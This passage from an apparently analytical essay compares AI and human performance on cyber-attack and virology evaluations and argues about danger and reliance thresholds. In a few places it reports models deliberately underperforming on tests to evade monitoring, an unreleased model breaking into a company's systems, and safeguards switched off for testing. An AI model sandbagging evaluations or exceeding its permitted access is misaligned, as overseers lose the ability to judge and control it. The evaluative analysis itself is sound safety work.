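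This threshold doesn't mention human performance, so OpenAI could judge the model by what it managed to do, without choosing a human reference or recruiting a sample of expert hackers. The threshold is still somewhat vague, because the framework doesn't specify how many systems count as "many".

"Cannot rule out" reverses the usual burden of proof. The null hypothesis is that the model has crossed the threshold, and safeguards are necessary unless the evaluator can reject it. Suppose the threshold is a known human score of 75%, and a model gets 70 out of 100 cases right. The one-sided 95% upper limit for its true score is about 77.5%, so the evaluator can't claim that the model has reached the human level, but can't rule it out either. If the model got 700 out of 1,000 right, the upper limit would be 72.4%, and the evaluator could rule out that it had reached the threshold.

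If a developer must add safeguards only when a test proves that its system outperforms humans, a small or careless test helps it avoid them. Requiring safeguards unless a test shows that the system does not outperform humans gives the developer a reason to test thoroughly, because a poor test would then trigger them.

OpenAI's alarm was correct. On September 1, 25 days later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that further tests had shown the model met the Critical threshold. If the company had waited for that conclusion, it would have spent more than three weeks developing a Critical model without the extra controls. But one correct alarm doesn't show how often this standard would give false ones.

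The episode also gives some idea of how much an alarm disrupts development. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in one kind of training for its latest models and a longer hold on its largest planned training run. New monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing used by the work it covered. The alarm was not the only reason for these measures, because OpenAI was also responding to an incident in which another of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Still, they suggest that a false alarm would have delayed work by weeks and used a good deal of computing power. The framework counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Because a false alarm does so much less harm than that, acting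 on a fairly small probability is easy to defend.

Crossing the threshold led to stronger safeguards and a delay, but OpenAI itself judged whether the safeguards were good enough. The framework calls for a halt to development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards for a Critical model. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company decided that its new safeguards were sufficient, restarted the large training run on August 28, and released the model on September 3. It initially limited the most advanced cybersecurity functions to a group of testers.

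Competition can also weaken a developer's response when a model crosses a threshold. OpenAI allows itself to reduce its safeguards if it confirms that another developer has released a model at the same level without comparable safeguards. It would have to acknowledge the change publicly, remain more protective than the other developer, and judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. Anthropic separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and doesn't promise to follow the stricter recommendations unless other developers do. So even a perfectly defined threshold wouldn't guarantee a particular level of safety.

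Anthropic had faced a similar problem with its research threshold six months before OpenAI's alarm. In February 2026 it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 didn't cross the threshold then in force, but added that this was getting harder to rule out with confidence and that its assessments were more subjective than it would like. It therefore published a report on the risk that the model would sabotage its work, similar to what the policy would have required if the model had crossed the threshold. Writing a report is much less disruptive than pausing, so it made sense to write one at a lower probability of a crossing.

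Showing that a model hasn't crossed a threshold may become even harder, because a low score doesn't always mean low ability. OpenAI treats any single round of tests as a lower bound on what a model can do, since users may later find better ways to draw out its abilities. A model may also do badly on purpose. When testers pushed GPT-6 Astra to evade monitoring, OpenAI found that it could deliberately underperform in tests without being caught. The company hadn't observed this in the model's normal behavior. Its framework calls for tests that overcome such underperformance or, failing that, a cautious upper estimate of the model's true ability. An evaluator who suspects underperformance can still treat a high score as evidence that a model has crossed a threshold, but needs more than a low score to conclude that it hasn't.

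## What superiority over humans shows about risk

A developer checking a model against a capability threshold wants to know whether it is dangerous, while a hospital considering letting an AI read scans unsupervised wants to know whether it can safely replace a doctor's judgment. Both may start from the same comparison with humans, but doing well under a single condition can be enough to make a model dangerous, whereas the hospital's AI can be unsafe to rely on if it fails under just one.

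If $a_c$ and $h_c$ are again the mean scores of the AI and the humans in condition $c$, the relevant figures are the AI's largest and smallest leads:

$$\max_c\,(a_c - h_c) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \min_c\,(a_c - h_c).$$

| | Mean lead | Largest lead | Smallest lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| System W | 10 | 25 | −20 |
| System X | 8.75 | 30 | −10 |
| System Y | 5 | 55 | −25 |
| System Z | 2.5 | 5 | 1 |

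Y has both the largest lead over humans and the largest deficit. If the scores measured skill at breaking into four kinds of network, Y would add the most to what human attackers can already do because of its lead. Its deficit would make it the riskiest replacement for the doctors if the scores measured care for four patient groups.

A reliance claim therefore calls for condition-by-condition dominance in every condition that matters to the people affected, or at least proof that the AI is not worse by more than an agreed margin. For danger claims, the closest of the earlier criteria is the increasing convex order, which gives most weight to the highest scores, but even that is too strict. Suppose a system scores 95 in condition 1 and zero in the other three. Its mean is 23.75, against 65 for the humans, so it fails the criterion, which requires a mean at least as high as theirs. Yet it leads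 by 55 points in condition 1, and an attacker would use it there.

The burden of proof also differs. Showing that a system is dangerous takes only one condition in which it can do serious harm, so anyone who says it is harmless has to cover every condition. When the question is whether to rely on a system, the person recommending it has to cover every condition.

### Rare successes and repeated attempts

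A danger claim can be true even if the AI usually fails in the condition concerned. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$ and the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

$$1 - (1-p)^n.$$

A system that succeeds 5% of the time and tries 60 times has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. A human expert who succeeds half the time but can try only once has a 50% chance. The system is more likely to cause damage, even though the expert's success rate per attempt, $p$, is ten times as high. When $p$ is small, about $3/p$ attempts give a 95% chance of at least one success. This is the formula for clean records, solved for the number of attempts instead of the rate.

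The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests AI models, provides a real example. Its simulated attack on a weakly defended company network, called The Last Ones, has 32 steps. Claude Mythos Preview finished the whole attack in three of its ten attempts, though it completed only 22 steps on average. If its true success rate is 30%, it would have a 96% chance of finishing at least once in nine attempts. Ten attempts are too few to estimate the rate precisely, and it could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

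Repeated attempts help only someone who can recognize a success. Sixty attempts at 5% produce three successes and 57 failures on average, and a person who picks one of the 60 results at random still has only a 5% chance of getting a good one. If a check accepts every success but also a tenth of the failures, about a third of the accepted results will be successes. An intruder usually knows at once whether he has got into a network, but someone trying to grow cells may have to wait days and then run a laboratory test to find out whether it worked.

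Independence is a strong assumption. Suppose a system always breaks into 5% of networks and never into the others. Its average success rate is still 5%, but 60 attempts on one randomly chosen network have only a 5% chance of success, the same as one attempt. An attacker who doesn't care which network they break into can try 60 different ones, which brings the chance back to 95%. In the repeated programming runs described earlier, the median correlation between runs on the same problem was 0.744, which is much closer to "always or never" than to independence.

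Defenders can also stop an attacker from trying again after a failed attempt. If they have a 10% chance of noticing each failure and permanently shut the attacker out once they notice one, the attacker's chance of succeeding within 60 attempts falls from 95% to 34%. With a 1% chance of noticing, it falls only to 82%.

Some tasks are beyond a model no matter how many attempts it gets. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that on one of several sets of cybersecurity challenges, GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of 22 at least once. On another set, which uses real software and hardware, it succeeded 63% of the time on easy challenges and 39% on hard ones, but solved none of those rated "Elite". The number of challenges solved at least once is the right kind of figure for a claim that a model is dangerous, provided that the evaluator also gives the number of attempts, since more attempts can raise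 the figure but never lower it.

### Copying, speed and cost

An attacker can make more attempts when each one is faster and costs less. Digital Today reports that GPT-5.5 took 10 minutes and 22 seconds to solve one of AISI's tasks, which might take a human security expert about 12 hours. At that speed, 60 consecutive attempts would take 10.4 hours, so the model could fail 59 times and still finish before the expert.

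Running copies at the same time shortens the wait further, since 60 copies take only as long as the slowest one. The copies allow more attempts but add no new skills. They all have the same blind spots, and a defender who learns to recognize one copy may be able to stop the rest.

If an attack attempt costs $k$ and succeeds with probability $p$, the average cost of a success is $k/p$. Suppose an expert charges $2,000 per attempt and succeeds half the time, while an AI costs $10 per attempt and succeeds 5% of the time. A success costs $4,000 on average with the expert and $200 with the AI, so the AI is 20 times cheaper per success even though it fails more often.

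In reliance claims, the same arithmetic counts against the AI. A system that makes a disastrous mistake in one decision out of 1,000 has a 63% chance of making at least one in 1,000 decisions. Copying the system also copies its weaknesses. Doctors have different blind spots, so a patient misdiagnosed by one can get a better answer from another. If copies of one AI replace the doctors, a second opinion may repeat the first mistake.

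Recent attacks suggest that AI can raise risk without outperforming human attackers at anything except speed, persistence and cost. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. According to the agency, the attackers exploited no new kinds of weakness, and their tools gave them no capability that a typical attacker lacked. AI made the attacks faster, more persistent and cheaper. Some of the rise may come from criminals using AI for attacks they would have carried out anyway, so it doesn't measure how much harm AI added. Martin (2026) also notes, in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, that when the NCSC's chief warned of an unprecedented rise in incidents in early November, experts had not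 yet seen exploitation grow in step with the number of flaws being discovered.

A model can also be good enough to attack a network well before it is reliable enough to manage a network's defenses unsupervised. In September, an NCSC official argued that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can, according to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026). The difference between the two kinds of claim offers one explanation. An attacker can ignore 59 failures, but a company that lets an AI manage its defenses has to deal with every mistake, such as shutting down the wrong server.

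### From a virology exam to the laboratory

In biology, the evidence that AI systems outperform humans comes mostly from written tests, but causing harm would require physical work. The best-known test is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which Jasper Götting and colleagues published in 2025. Virologists wrote and reviewed its questions, which cover laboratory methods and troubleshooting experiments, and left out explicitly hazardous material. The full test has 279 questions, 172 of them with images, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

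Each question lists several statements, and the test-taker must pick all the correct ones. Experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use any resource except language models and colleagues. They averaged about 22%, while OpenAI's o3, the best model at the time, scored 43.8%. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) recounts that o3 outscored 94% of the virologists on questions from their own specialties.

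The scoring makes experts look less knowledgeable than they are, because a question counts as wrong if even one statement is misjudged. Suppose a question has seven statements and a test-taker judges each one independently. Someone who is right about 81% of statements gets about 22% of questions right, and someone who is right about 89% gets about 44%. The model's score was twice the experts', but the difference in knowledge may have been much smaller.

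Newer models still score near or above the best earlier results. The *Beam Model Technical Report*, from November 2026, places Beam among the highest-performing models on the 107 questions without images, on which experts scored 21.1%. The result doesn't extend to the other 172 questions, which require a model to interpret images, much as a person at a laboratory bench has to interpret what they see.

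All these results are about AI working alone. Zhang and colleagues tested whether AI also helps novices, using eight sets of computer-based biology tasks. On the VCT, novices scored 5.1% with ordinary internet access and 27.7% when they could also use language models. Experts scored 22.2%. Novices with language models beat the experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores.

The assisted novices often did worse than the models did alone. On a molecular biology test, the best model scored 49.2%, experts 32.5% and assisted novices 25.3%. The novices apparently ignored good answers or failed to ask for them.

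The VCT figures come from only ten people, who alternated between working with and without AI and were not assigned at random. Zhang and colleagues also describe novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate across all the tests, but this figure is an odds ratio. Accuracy itself rose about 3.5-fold, from about 5% to just over 17%, which is still a large effect.

A randomized trial in a real laboratory found much less. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. The participants spent eight weeks in summer 2025 on five tasks that together model the production of a virus, using a harmless one. Half, chosen at random, could use the internet and the leading language models of the time, which ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The other half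 had only the internet. Earlier studies of hands-on work had mostly been pilots with ten people or fewer, or had covered only short tasks.

| | With AI (77 people) | Internet only (76 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Completed the cell culture task | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Four people with AI and five without it completed the core tasks. The difference in cell culture was just short of statistical significance ($p = 0.059$), though it was significant among participants who attended nearly every session. The AI group also got further on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Those steps are not independent evidence, because a person who reaches a late step has usually passed the earlier ones.

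The trial doesn't show that AI made no difference. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. With so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The 95% confidence interval for the AI group's success rate runs from about a quarter of the internet group's rate to 2.6 times that rate. When the researchers pooled all the tasks after the fact, they estimated that AI makes success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

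### How both findings can hold

A model can answer virology questions better than nearly all virologists and still add little to what a novice achieves in a laboratory, because laboratory work requires more than knowledge. Suppose novices succeed only if they know what to do and have the manual skill to do it. If AI raises the chance of the first from 40% to 80% and the chance of the second stays at 10%, the chance of success doubles from 4% to 8%. In a trial with 77 people in each group, that means about three successes without AI and six with it, a difference that a trial of this size would usually fail to detect.

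The trial gives some reasons to think this is what happened. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single language model, probably because watching someone handle cells teaches things that text can't. For the DNA assembly task, the models often gave wrong sequences and materials, which a novice is unlikely to notice. A novice also may not know what to ask, whereas virologists write the VCT's questions in exact technical language. Two in five people in the AI group never uploaded an image.

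More generally, Burden argues that the point of an evaluation is to predict what a system will do elsewhere, and that a test which predicts well for one kind of test-taker may not do so for another. A virologist who does well on the VCT is probably good in the laboratory too, because people learn the theory and the practice together. A language model learned from text, so its score isn't the same evidence of laboratory skill, and neither is the score of a novice who copies its answers.

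Neither finding settles whether AI makes biological attacks more likely. The exam is evidence that a model answers these questions better than nearly all virologists working alone, and the trial is evidence that the models of mid-2025 didn't greatly help typical novices within eight weeks. But a claim about danger has to cover the most capable people who might attempt an attack, and they may have some training, more time and better models. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. The models are now more than a year old, and a trial of current ones that included some participants with basic laboratory skills would be much more informative.

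Repeated attempts also help less in biology than in hacking. Participants in the trial could try each task as often as they liked, but nearly all still failed at least one core task. Each attempt took days of their own work, which additional copies of the model could not do for them.

### A break-in with no human baseline

Evaluators can sometimes show that an AI system has a dangerous ability without comparing it with people. In December 2026, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* reported that two OpenAI models had broken into the hardest simulated company network AISI had built. The main finding describes what the models did, so it would stand whether human hackers found the network easy or impossible.

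AISI spent five months building the network, Zero Energy, with a security firm. Unlike its earlier networks, this one had no deliberately planted way in. Constantin (2026) gives the results in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*:

| | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
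| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Its 12 runs must have taken at least 124 hours in total, but AISI tested it over only four days, so more than one copy must have been running at once.

The model succeeded in all 12 runs on this network, so its true success rate there is at least 78%, with 95% confidence. The runs are weaker evidence about other networks, because they sample only one. This matters less for a danger claim than for a reliance claim, since success on one well-protected network is enough to show that the model can do it.

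AISI switched off the model's cyber safeguards, so the result doesn't apply to the public version with its safeguards working. Thesis9 explains in *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The result is good evidence only that the model, without safeguards, can compromise a hardened network that nobody is actively defending.

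Active defenders would lower the success rate, but how much protection they would provide depends on what happens after a failed attempt. Suppose they reduced the rate to 5% per attempt. Sixty attempts at $168 each would cost about $10,000 and give a 95% chance of at least one success if the attempts were independent. Repeated attempts on one target probably wouldn't be independent, because a competent team that caught the first intrusion would close the route it had used. An attacker who tried 60 different targets once each would avoid that problem, unless the targets shared what they learned.

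### Is human level the right threshold?

These cases support the argument that human level is the wrong threshold for risk. An AI well below human level can be dangerous, for instance if it rarely succeeds but tries often, while Stockfish is harmless even though it plays chess far better than any human. The risk of a particular harm depends on whether the system has the abilities that harm requires, and a system that has them is not safe just because it lacks other human abilities.

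People can also easily overestimate which abilities an AI needs to cause harm. KataGo beats professional Go players in normal games without being able to judge rings of stones correctly, a skill one might have expected it to need. Similarly, an AI with poor judgment about which flaw to attack could compensate by trying every one. Anyone who waits for an AI to match people at every part of a job may therefore be late to notice that it has already done the job another way.

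OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity fits this argument because it includes no comparison with human performance. AISI considers the Zero Energy results consistent with OpenAI's view that both models meet that threshold.

The main reply is that a comparison with humans gives readers and lawmakers a scale they already know. Few people can tell how alarming 22 out of 32 steps is, so it helps to know AISI's estimate that the whole attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI also uses human expert time to track progress, as Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes. AISI estimates the length of the tasks that models can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long human experts need for them. In February 2026, it estimated that this length was doubling every 4.7 months at 80% reliability.

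A human comparison also helps show how much an AI changes the risk. If thousands of people could have broken into Zero Energy within a week, GPT-6.2 Astra mainly makes such attacks cheaper. If only a few elite teams could have done it, the model without its safeguards would give a rare ability to anyone with $168. These are very different problems for a government, and 12 successes out of 12 don't show which one it faces.

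The reply is right about the unit but doesn't justify the threshold, because one can measure a task in expert hours without waiting for the AI to beat the expert. The appropriate reliability level also depends on the use. An 80% success rate is a sensible standard for someone who wants to delegate work, but an attacker who can try 60 times needs only 5%, and the tasks a model completes 5% of the time may be much longer than those it completes 80% of the time. For a danger claim, the most useful report would give the success rate, the cost per attempt, the defenses in place, and the time and cost for human experts.

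Claims about whether to rely on an AI need a human comparison, because a human would otherwise do the work. If an AI misses 5% of cancers in every patient group and the doctors it would replace miss 10%, its errors are a reason for caution but not a reason to accept the doctors' higher error rate. An AI that can break into computer systems, however, is no less able to do so because a human hacker succeeds twice as often.
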